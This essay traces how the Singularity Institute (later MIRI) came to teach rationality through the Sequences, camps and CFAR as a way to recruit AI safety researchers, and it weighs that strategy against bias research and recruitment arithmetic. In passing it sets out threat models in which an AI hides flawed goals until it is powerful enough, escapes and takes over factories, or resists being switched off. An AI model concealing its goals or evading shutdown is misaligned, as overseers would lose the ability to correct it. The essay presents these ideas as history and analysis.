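# Teaching rationality as a way to produce AI safety researchers

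## How an institute for Friendly AI came to teach rationality

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity concerned with machines more intelligent than people. From about 2006, the institute put much of its effort into teaching people to reason better, through essays, fiction, summer camps and workshops. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected that some of their readers and students would come to see advanced AI as a danger and start working on the problem. In 2012, the workshops moved into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

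### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was twenty when the institute began, and at first he wanted above all to reach advanced AI soon. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he called building a "seed AI" his life goal. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as a general-purpose AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. Such a program might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of revision. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote at the start of 2000, laid out a strategy for creating an AI before nanotechnology arrived. (The Singularity here means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.) By September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because he now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed,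 so that a small charity could perhaps build one itself.

Yudkowsky had not yet worked out why a superintelligence would behave well. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice first compiled, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

That realisation led to what the institute's staff called AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Part of the argument comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, with which Yudkowsky later opened his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The rest of the argument concerns goals. In 2003 Bill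 Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was defending a proposal to have an AI learn to value human happiness as it shows in faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that an AI with that goal could satisfy it by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight. If he was right, tests on a weak system would reveal little about a strong one, and the designers would have to find the fault by reasoning beforehand. Hibbard did not accept this analysis.

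Friendly AI was the institute's name for a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. The capital letter marks a technical term, which does not refer to a program's manners. Somebody has to specify the goals, and the mannequin example shows how a plausible specification can go wrong. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" attempted a specification in which, roughly, the machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The goals also have to stay the same while a seed AI keeps rewriting itself, because any rewrite could alter them. In a February 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, the institute's staff said one of their main research questions was how to build something that modifies its own source code "while holding a constant overall goal", according to the notes of GiveWell's co-founder, Karnofsky.

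The institute's change from building AI quickly to making it safe is harder to date than summaries suggest. The Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a charity that set out to accelerate AI and has concentrated on the risks since 2005, but the institute was working on safety well before then. When it obtained its tax exemption in the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky sent out an announcement, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects of study and mentioned plans to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects. He also said the institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. In 2001, then, Yudkowsky saw safety as a property of the machine he meant to build, and he saw no conflict between building it quickly and making it safe.

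The institute continued to support work on building AI after 2005. It had begun developing a programming language for AI, called Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, but its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), still carried an "AI Project Update" in May 2004. In 2008 the institute gave a grant that helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project to create general AI under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. That October he published an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", explaining why he did not find the case for AI risk convincing.

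The tax returns quoted in Timelines show that the institute's stated purpose changed gradually. From 2000 to 2006, it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added fostering a research community. In 2010 it replaced the reference to developing the AI with "theory and particulars", and mentioned humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. By 2013 the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence had become the last of four items, qualified by "as necessary".

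Staff also grew wary of advancing AI research in general. They told Karnofsky in 2011 that their mission was to have Friendly AI exist before the unfriendly kind, and that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AI could work against it. Karnofsky was sceptical, because he thought a group with real insight should be able to turn some of it into harmless products such as speech recognition, and gain money and credibility. The staff's caution left the institute with few ways to prove its competence to outsiders, and kept it from attracting engineers in the usual way, by building something impressive and publishing it.

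### A very small field

Anna Salamon, who joined this work in 2008 and later led CFAR, remembers the field as "appallingly" empty. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) estimates that the total effort on AI risk at that time was perhaps five full-time equivalents, spread across perhaps twenty people. She was guessing from memory seventeen years later and could only count people she had heard of. But even if the true total were two or three times higher, the field would still have been smaller than one university department.

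In early 2011 the institute's staff gave Karnofsky rough estimates of its finances. It spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The notes list four full-time employees. Yudkowsky, the best paid at about $80,000, was writing two books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition. Several others received room and board, and some of them also received $1,500 a month.

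The institute was so small that when Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning, it had much less capacity for research on Friendly AI. The staff saw themselves as still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project. They did not have the right team for it, and they thought that once they did, the project could cost several million dollars a year.

### What "rationality" meant

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. A woman at a party thinks the last train leaves at midnight, then reads 11.40 on the timetable and changes her mind. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that achieve one's goals. She wants to sleep in her own bed, so she says goodbye at 11.15. A cognitive bias is an error that people make repeatedly and in the same direction. If the walk to the station took her twenty minutes every time and she still allowed ten, psychologists would call this the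 planning fallacy.

On his personal website, Yudkowsky names probability theory and decision theory as the formal mathematics of rationality. He credits experimental psychology, above all the study of cognitive biases, with showing how people think in practice. The "challenge", he writes, is to apply this knowledge to life.

### What the institute looked for in a researcher

The institute's early requirements had little to do with teaching. Yudkowsky wrote a page for would-be recruits, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", probably in about 2003, and a later blog post, *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, reprints parts of it. He wrote that any decent "True Hacker" should be able to do the tasks that the team could separate from the deep problems of AI. There might therefore be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", with very tight competition. These recruits would need programming ability, experience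 and sustained, reliable output. Some advance knowledge of cognitive science would help, and the team would probably work in Java.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold a person's reckless youth against them for ever. He was joking, but his distrust of formal qualifications was serious, and his essay *Above-Average AI Scientists* helps to explain it. In it, he describes sitting at lunch beside a man who was running his own project to build general AI. Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, and the man turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky realised then that nobody had to pass any test before starting such a project. One anecdote cannot show that AI researchers in general reasoned badly, but it shows that Yudkowsky thought the usual routes into the field failed to check whether a clever person could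 also weigh evidence on a question outside his speciality.

Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard that a flawed design can look sound until the machine is powerful. If so, people who cannot notice their own mistakes are unfit to design one, however well they program. He was already acting on something like this view in April 2003, when he told readers of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". In the same message, which Timelines summarises, he said he hoped to attract those programmers with a book on the theory and human practice of rationality. Recruiting programmers this way makes sense if he wanted people who cared about reasoning well. The director, Tyler Emerson, arrived in March 2004, but the book took far longer.

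Shorter texts came first. "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" appeared in 2003 and teaches Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it runs:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterward. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having the disease, or about 7.5%. People new to the problem tend to guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

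"A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" followed in January 2005 and applies the same mathematics to scientific theories. A theory must divide a fixed total of probability among the possible outcomes, and it gets credit only for the share it gave to the outcome that occurs. A theory that would have fitted any outcome gives each one so little probability that it explains nothing. "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", from 2006, describes habits of mind without the mathematics. These include curiosity, precision, and relinquishment, which is the readiness to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it.

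The institute paid for this work and treated it as its own. It announced the 2005 essay on its news page, and the online version of the Bayes text includes a request that readers who find Yudkowsky's pages on rationality useful consider donating to the institute. None of these texts requires any interest in AI. They could help a doctor or a juror as well as a programmer preparing for the job, which made it easy to move from screening for good reasoners to producing them. Yudkowsky made that move when, as he put it in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he turned after years of bogging down to "the job of creating rationalists".

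The requirement stayed in place. In 2003 Yudkowsky had hoped that good reasoners would come to him. By 2012 the institute's staff were planning for a Friendly AI team again, and *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post in a series on ways to reduce AI risk, discusses "attracting and creating" people who are trustworthy, altruistic and highly capable. The plan was to first find people with mathematical talent and then train them in AI risk and rationality.

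### Chronology

The dates below come from Timelines, except for those of the 2011 camp, which staff gave to Karnofsky that February as a plan.

- **27 July 2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporate the Singularity Institute.
- **November 2006:** The economist Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Yudkowsky goes on to publish most of the Sequences, his linked essays on reasoning.
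- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community website, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material.
- **Summer 2011:** The institute holds its first rationality camps, including a "Rationality Bootcamp" due to run from the first week of June to mid-August.
- **8 May 2012:** A progress report announces the name Center for Applied Rationality for what staff had been calling the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org".
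- **30 January 2013:** The Singularity Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

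## The reasoning behind the indirect route

Yudkowsky never set out the case for teaching rationality as a single argument. Parts of it are in a book chapter on bias that he drafted in 2006, and other parts in two blog posts of March 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, explained more of the motive after the fact. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Direct appeals about advanced AI had brought in too few capable people.
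2. Judging AI risk well takes unusual resistance to bias.
3. People can learn that resistance in a general form, without studying AI.
4. Some of those who learn it will then see the case for working on AI risk.
5. Some of those who see the case will be able to do the research.

If all five claims are true, a charity that needs AI researchers can sensibly spend years teaching strangers about probability. By 2009 psychologists had plenty of evidence that people misjudge risks, but much less that teaching corrects this. The institute's evidence that clear thinking leads people to worry about AI came mainly from people who said this had happened to them.

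### Why direct appeals had stalled

In *Rationality*, posted on 29 March 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that some causes struggle because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see their merit. He thought his institute was an extreme case, so he had "explicitly recursed" on the job of creating rationalists. In programming, a procedure recurses when it calls itself on a smaller task that has to be done first.

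Muehlhauser gave a fuller account in a February 2013 comment replying to JoshuaFox (2013). *The Singularity Wars* had praised the rationality work as a way to bring in researchers and organisers, but called it a distraction from AI risk. Muehlhauser replied that the focus was deliberate. He said that while the institute wrote about high technology, it "wasn't locating/creating enough people" who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking, and the institute returned to arguing the AI case once that community existed. Fox explained that he had doubted the institute needed another way to recruit because he had found its website by chance in 2005. Muehlhauser agreed that useful people had arrived that way, "but not enough of them", and Fox conceded the point.

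Neither man gave figures, and Muehlhauser, who joined after the change of course, was describing other people's decision. Even if recruitment had stalled, poor reasoning among the public is only one possible cause. Yudkowsky mentions another in the same post. The incoming president of an unnamed organisation had noticed that it got little response when it told people its work was the best thing they could do. The X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, did far better by offering rich people "a cool thing" to do. An organisation with that problem could change its pitch instead of teaching people to reason.

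The institute could also write more clearly. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised it in 2012, twelve years after its founding. Muehlhauser, then its executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". Some of the clever people who ignored the institute's case may have done so because parts of it had not been set out clearly.

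### How biases distort the judgement of large risks

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that thinking about catastrophe takes special care. The chapter gathers the results of psychologists' experiments. He wrote it alongside a chapter on AI and sent both drafts to several mailing lists in one message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006).

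One of the biases it covers is scope neglect, the failure to care more about a problem when it is much bigger. Desvousges and colleagues asked people how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets that would stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Three groups heard that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and they offered on average $80, $78 and $88 respectively. People do little better with human lives. When Carson and Mitchell raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove the risk rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

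Because of scope neglect, somebody who goes by feeling will rank human extinction beside ordinary disasters, even though it would kill thousands of times as many people. This helps to explain why donors might overlook the institute. It has less bearing on whether the institute was right, because scope neglect affects how much people care about a harm of a given size, and somebody without it could still think the chance of an AI catastrophe was close to zero.

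The conjunction fallacy does concern probability. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, to 88 undergraduates and had them rank eight statements about her. Of these students, 89% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the ranking breaks a basic rule of probability:

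P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In case the students had misread the question, Tversky and Kahneman had 125 others bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. Of these students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red, although the same sequence without the first green was also on offer. The longer sequence is only two-thirds as likely to start at any given roll. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983, while another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group gave higher estimates.

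This fallacy is awkward for people who warn about AI. A story might say that a certain laboratory builds a program in a certain year, and that the program then escapes and takes over the world's factories. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely. Yudkowsky says he has made this mistake himself. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter he thought this was "complete gibberish".

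He also points out that the error can produce false comfort. If a technology is said to be safe because it has five safeguards, and the failure of any one would be fatal, then all five have to hold. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the time, and people tend to guess higher. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent 10% events will happen, which is 52%. Yudkowsky treats human extinction as a case of this second kind, since any of several dangers could cause it. But the argument for AI risk alone has several parts that must all be true: people build the machine, it surpasses them, its goals are wrong, and nobody stops it. A defender can answer that goals can go wrong in many ways, which makes that part likelier. A reader who knows about the conjunction fallacy still needs to know something about AI to decide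 how the parts fit together.

Yudkowsky's last example comes from social psychology. Latané and Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people waited together, they reported it 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People look around, see that others are calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. In 2008, perhaps twenty people in the world were working on AI risk, so anyone who looked around saw a great many calm people. Some of them were AI researchers, though, and unlike the actors, who had been instructed to stay calm, they may have been calm because they knew the subject.

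The best support for the indirect route is an experiment on bias in which Kachelmeier and Shehata offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary, and the bias remained. Yudkowsky concluded that telling people the survival of humanity is at stake will not make them reason better, because they do not know how. If he was right, the institute would gain little by repeating its warnings more forcefully.

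He gave a talk on the same biases at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. A writer covering it for The New Atlantis thought the conjunction fallacy a ridiculous example, because "plausible" does not mean "probable" and people reasonably find a story more believable when it includes causes. The experiment with the die answers that objection, since the students were betting money on coloured faces and had no story to go by. The writer's other complaint is harder to dismiss. How much a country should spend on distant threats and on football depends partly on what people value, which a lesson in probability will not settle.

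Most of these experiments concern birds, bank tellers and dice, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet studied the psychology of existential risks experimentally. Some of the errors could also lead people to overrate the danger of AI. In another study in the chapter, people overestimated rare, newsworthy causes of death and thought homicide killed more people than stomach cancer. Rebellious robots are very newsworthy, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as documentaries. So a person with fewer biases might fear AI less. The evidence supports the claim that AI risk is hard to judge, but it doesn't establish which judgement is correct.

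### Whether people can learn to resist bias

The chapter on bias also has some evidence on teaching, from an experiment in which Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question. Well-judged ranges would miss 2% of the time. One group's ranges missed 34% of the time at first, and 19% after the researchers had scored their answers and explained the problem at length. Training therefore removed a little under half of the excess errors. These people had practised on the same kind of question they were later tested on and had received prompt feedback, which nobody can give a student on whether AI will destroy civilisation.

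Simple warnings did much worse. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in taking no precautions against a flood. Among those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 24% said yes, compared with 57% of those who knew that it had. The researchers told another group about the flood and warned them against hindsight bias, and 56% of that group found the city negligent.

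Teaching students to find fallacies in other people's arguments could leave them worse off. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and found that the politically knowledgeable ones were more prone to bias because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky writes that each new rule of reasoning he learns makes him "that much stupider" if he applies it only to claims he dislikes.

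*Raising the Sanity Waterline*, which Yudkowsky posted on 12 March 2009, gives the fullest treatment of the claim that good reasoning can be taught in a general form. The sanity waterline is his image for the general level of reasoning in a population, which submerges particular errors as it rises. He regarded religion as one such error and used it for a thought experiment. He imagined a teacher who may not mention religion or hint at it, and a survey five years later that compares the students with a control group. He asked what the teacher could have taught that would lead more of the students to give up their faith.

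Yudkowsky's answer includes the rules of evidence, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), the difference between an explanation and a phrase that only stops people from asking questions, and the skill of changing one's mind. He thought a quick introduction to nearly all of this would fit into "a four-credit undergraduate course with no prerequisites". He also thought the religious belief of two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, showed that they had never taken such a course.

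Aumann is a poor example for someone who believes in rationality courses, because he already knew the theory. He had proved a famous theorem about when reasoners who follow Bayes' theorem must agree. If he was wrong about religion, as Yudkowsky thought, then a person can master the rules of evidence and still not apply them to every question. Someone could fail to apply them to AI in the same way. Yudkowsky gave a related caution in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* in April 2009, telling readers that he had developed his techniques for his own projects and that their "mileage may vary".

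The thought experiment, with AI in place of religion, would make a good test of the institute's plan. A teacher would spend a term on evidence and probability without mentioning AI, and someone would later ask the students and a control group about AI risk. Measuring the waterline itself is harder. When LessWrong members reread the 2009 post in 2013, in *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline*, one of them asked what evidence there was that the waterline had risen. This reader suggested counting horoscopes or the money people spend on homeopathy, but people who gave those up might take up new nonsense that wasn't being counted.

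### Whether clear thinkers come to the same conclusion

In 2011, Muehlhauser began a set of online essays on machine superintelligence with one about reasoning, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. He wrote that his understanding of rationality "is the main reason I take the problems of machine superintelligence seriously". He was addressing atheists and sceptics in particular. He thought they had useful maxims, such as the one that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but that these were loose rules of thumb. What he called technical rationality adds probability theory, decision theory and psychology, which Yudkowsky also used.

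This could change somebody's mind about AI. A sceptic who knows only the maxim may dismiss talk of human extinction as an extraordinary claim. The same person using decision theory would multiply the probability of extinction by the number of deaths. If there were a 1% chance of an event that killed all seven billion people alive in 2011, the expected loss would be 70 million lives, and a charity working to prevent it would be worth considering. But the 1% is invented, and decision theory cannot supply the real figure.

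Muehlhauser's testimony appears sincere, and it describes the change Yudkowsky hoped for. But it is one man's account of his own mind, and he went on to lead the institute. He could not know what he would have thought if he had read the arguments about AI without the ones about bias. People who learned the same material and were unconcerned about AI had little reason to write about it.

Some of those who disagreed did write about it. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* is by a member who had been running a twice-monthly reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays, the Sequences, and so knew them better than most. It argues that the Sequences taught people, by example, to reason without empirical evidence, and that social engagement on LessWrong then conditioned them to think this was fine. As a result, it says, well-meaning people were disparaging the sort of progress that could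 end human suffering.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also reject the case for AI catastrophe. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and have a commercial reason to reject that case. They complain that people who worry about AI have no standard argument that a critic could answer. On a forum that reprinted the essay, one reader responded that Yudkowsky's Sequences had already dealt with people who insist on empirical evidence alone. The reader may have been right. But if a community treats disagreement about AI as a symptom of bad reasoning, nobody can refute the claim that clear thinkers will see the danger, because anyone who doesn't see it no longer counts as a clear thinker.

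### Bystanders, donors and researchers

Yudkowsky wrote in *Rationality* that many of the rationalists he created would have no interest in his project, "and that's fine". Other causes would gain from clearer thinking too. He mentions atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, which are almost unrelated, but supporters of both could spend some time on the general skill of facing an unwelcome fact. Each campaign would lose some of the people it taught and gain some taught by others. The campaigns could also save effort by sharing teaching material.

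For this to work, campaigners have to accept that "You can't capture all the value you create", and must sometimes refrain from promoting their cause, even if it is the best in the world. Yudkowsky asked supporters of different causes not to see themselves as competing for a limited supply of rationalists, because they could increase both the supply and the amount each person was willing to give. He argued that people keep their money in separate mental accounts and like to spread their donations, so hearing about a second charity may increase the total they give. He recognized that some groups might recruit from the shared pool without contributing to it, and proposed that any shared website could stop listing them. CFAR and the institute later found this advice hard to follow.

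Yudkowsky's reasoning fits donors well but researchers badly, because a person can give to two charities in the same month but can hardly hold two full-time research posts. A gifted mathematician who takes up climate modelling is lost to Friendly AI research, even if supporters of the two causes cooperate. The post mentions supporters and "supportive bystanders" but not researchers, whom the institute needed most.

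A tolerant bystander only has to hear about AI risk without laughing, and perhaps not obstruct people who work on it. The institute could use millions of bystanders. A donor must believe the argument firmly enough to pay for the work, and a few thousand donors, or one rich one, could support a small institute. A researcher has to be able to produce new mathematics. In his chapter on bias, Yudkowsky explains why clear thinking is not enough. He doubts that an expert on biases could check physicists' work without being able to read the equations, and he wants the same person to have both kinds of knowledge. He also describes silencing a lawyer who had made up his own theory of physics by asking whether he would advise a friend to go to court without a lawyer.

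Raising the general level of reasoning is therefore a different job from finding a few exceptional mathematicians. A school course that improved a million people slightly would create plenty of tolerant bystanders but barely change the number of people who can prove hard theorems, which depends on talent and years of practice. A recruiter who wants researchers would do better to go where young mathematicians already gather and spend a long time with each of them. By 2012 the institute's staff were thinking similarly and planned to find mathematically talented people first and teach them rationality afterwards.

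### The chain as a product

The whole plan comes down to a multiplication:

researchers = people reached × share who learn × share persuaded × share able × share who take up the work

Each share is a fraction of the people who passed the previous step. For example, the share persuaded is the fraction of people with improved reasoning who then accept the case for AI risk. The table compares three ways of recruiting, using invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

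| | Essays for everybody | Direct appeal to mathematicians | Rationality teaching for mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Share who learn | 10% | no teaching (100%) | 50% |
| Share persuaded | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Share able | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Share who take up the work | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Researchers** | **4** | **1** | **5** |

On these figures, the essays produce four times as many researchers as the direct appeal, but this depends on a large audience and on 1% of the persuaded readers being able to do the research. If the audience were more like the general public and only 0.1% were able to do it, the essays would yield 0.4 of a researcher. Better writing could not make up the difference, because persuading every reader who learned from the essays, instead of 20% of them, would raise the total only to two. For essays with a wide readership,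 the result therefore depends mainly on the share of persuaded readers who can do the research.

The direct appeal depends most on the share of people it persuades. Half the mathematicians could do the work, but 98% of them reject the argument. If a clearer paper or a better speaker raised the share persuaded from 2% to 8%, the direct appeal would match the essays without anyone teaching rationality. Yudkowsky's case for the indirect route therefore depends on him not being able to make that modest improvement.

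Teaching the mathematicians comes out best in the table because it works on both weak points. The result also depends on the assumption that half of them learn, compared with a tenth of the essay readers, which might be fair if the teacher meets them in person for several weeks. Teaching in person costs far more per person than putting an essay online. But the essays took Yudkowsky years that he could have spent on Friendly AI. A full comparison would have to count that time and subtract the people who would have become researchers anyway.

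### How the same recruits could appear without any training effect

Suppose that 1,000 people read the Sequences to the end, and that 50 of them later worry about AI, compared with one in every 1,000 people who never opened the site. The essays may have changed the minds of 49 readers, or the difference may come from who chose to read them. Long essays on probability by a man who thinks AI may end the world will attract an unusual group. Perhaps all 50 already enjoyed abstract argument and would have accepted the case for AI risk the first time they heard it. The training effect would then be zero, and the selection effect would account for the whole difference.

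The essays could still have been worth writing. Some of those 50 might never have heard of AI risk if they had not come to LessWrong to read about bias, and they would be counterfactual recruits even if their reasoning had not improved. Others might have come across the institute's website by themselves, as Fox did in 2005, and would not count as recruits gained through the essays. Muehlhauser's phrase "locating/creating" covers both finding people and changing them. The difference matters even to an institute that only wants researchers, because it affects what to do next. The teaching itself would be worth improving and repeating if it changed people, but if the essays mainly helped the institute find them, a mathematics competition or an advertisement could do that more cheaply.

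Muehlhauser believed that technical rationality had led to his concern about AI, and he may have been right. It's also possible that he was already inclined to take strange arguments seriously, and that this drew him to both technical rationality and AI risk.

A teacher could separate the two effects by recruiting willing mathematicians, randomly choosing half for the teaching, giving everybody the same talk about AI, and counting how many in each half were working on it several years later. Random selection would make the halves alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The trial would need to be large, however. Suppose it had 500 people in each half and produced the invented results in the table, with five researchers from the taught half and one from the other. Even if the teaching did nothing, six researchers would split at least five to one in favour of the taught half about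 11% of the time.

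## Teaching through essays and fiction

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, and for long stretches he posted an essay almost every day. He thought he needed that many to lead readers with no special interest in AI from everyday mistakes in reasoning to the conclusion, which sounds like science fiction, that a machine might destroy humanity without bearing it any ill will.

### Inferential distance

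Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion a speaker wants to reach. In "Expecting Short Inferential Distances", from October 2007, Yudkowsky suggested that people underestimate it because their ancestors lived in small bands where everyone knew much the same things. Someone who found an oasis only needed to tell the others where it was, because they already knew what water was for. Speakers still expect to be one step away from their listeners. When the real distance is ten steps, they leave out most of the argument, so their listeners hear a strange, unsupported claim and decide that the speaker is crazy.

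In one of his examples, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists learn early on how often simple theories have succeeded. Someone without that background will wonder what simplicity has to do with it, so she will have to go back and explain why it matters.

Warnings about AI meet the same difficulty. A dinner guest who announces that AI may wipe out humanity is assuming that a program could become far cleverer than its makers, that it could still be indifferent to people, and that nobody could switch it off. If the other guests have never considered any of this, they will probably laugh, because, on Yudkowsky's theory, the speaker has skipped the earlier steps of the argument.

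The more steps an argument has, the fewer readers are likely to accept all of it. If readers have a 90% chance of accepting each step, independently of the others, 59% will accept all of a five-step argument but only 35% will accept all of a ten-step one. The conclusion also becomes less probable with every step that has to be true. Yudkowsky warns about this in his chapter on bias, but readers who have agreed with ten plausible essays in a row can easily forget to apply the warning to his own argument.

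### From evidence to machines without human values

The Sequences contain hundreds of essays, though one reading path covers only about ten. The earliest essay in LessWrong's *Article summaries* is "The Martial Art of Rationality" (2006), in which Yudkowsky compares reasoning to a martial art because anyone can train it, though progress is harder to check than in fighting. Over the following months he described particular biases, including scope neglect, which makes 2,000 birds feel as important as 200,000.

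Eliezer Yudkowsky deliberately avoided examples from current politics. "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" advises people who teach rationality to take any political examples from the distant past, because readers treat arguments about current politics as weapons for their own side. "A Fable of Science and Politics" invents an underground society divided over whether the sky is blue or green, and describes how several citizens react when they finally see it, so that readers can recognise the behaviour without having a party to defend.

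Other essays from 2007 are about what beliefs are for. In "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", two people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Yudkowsky asks what each expects to observe. Both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up a crash, so they disagree only about the meaning of the word "sound". Readers learn to distinguish a person's ideas about the world from the world itself.

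In "Mind Projection Fallacy" (2008), he applied that distinction to other minds. The covers of old science-fiction magazines often showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist painted as though the woman's attractiveness were a property any creature would notice, when it depended on his own brain. A giant insect would presumably be attracted to its own species instead.

Yudkowsky also used an example from professional science. Some biologists before the mid-1960s believed that predators would evolve to have fewer young so as not to exhaust their prey, a solution a considerate person might choose. When the biologist Michael Wade later bred flour beetles in the laboratory, selecting the groups with the smallest populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. This kept the numbers down in a way the earlier biologists hadn't considered, probably because they would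 never have wanted to do it. Yudkowsky thought this showed how people go wrong when they predict an inhuman process by asking what they would do in its place.

Yudkowsky extended the point to machines in "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (2008). Human brains are all built to nearly the same plan, so they occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. A programmer with a trillion bits could specify about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. A claim about all of them, such as "every intelligent being will come to value kindness", is false if there is a single exception, while the claim that some possible mind cares only about paper clips needs only one example to be true. He therefore distrusted anyone who began a sentence with "any sufficiently intelligent mind would".

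This argument shows that minds without human values are possible, but not that people are likely to build one. Engineers don't pick programs at random from all possible programs. They are people themselves and want a product that people can use, so they might build a mind similar to a human one without much trouble.

One hopeful version of this idea is that people could bring up an AI lovingly, like a child. Yudkowsky's answer was the "detached lever fallacy". *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of part of the collected essays, explains it with a lever on a ship's bridge. Someone who removes the lever will find that it no longer steers anything, because the machinery was below deck. Similarly, loving parents affect a child because human genes build a brain that responds to them. Even then, the child doesn't simply copy what it sees, which is why nobody can raise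 a perfectly selfless one. A program not built to respond to affection would gain nothing from it.

The route ends with essays from January 2009. People understand each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they want to help partly because they share the other's feelings. According to LessWrong's summaries of that year's posts, Yudkowsky did not expect this empathy from an arbitrary AI that chose whichever action scored best by its own measure. Such an AI would treat people as one more complicated system to predict or rearrange. He also argued that people like novelty, though they don't tire of breathing, and that a machine with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. In "Value Is Fragile", he concluded that a future whose goals did not inherit human morals in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth".

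None of this requires programming, and each essay is easy to follow if the reader has accepted the ones before it. The early essays rest on psychologists' experiments and the one about predators rests on Wade's beetle experiment, but the last ones, about AI itself, rest mostly on imagined cases.

### Two months without AI

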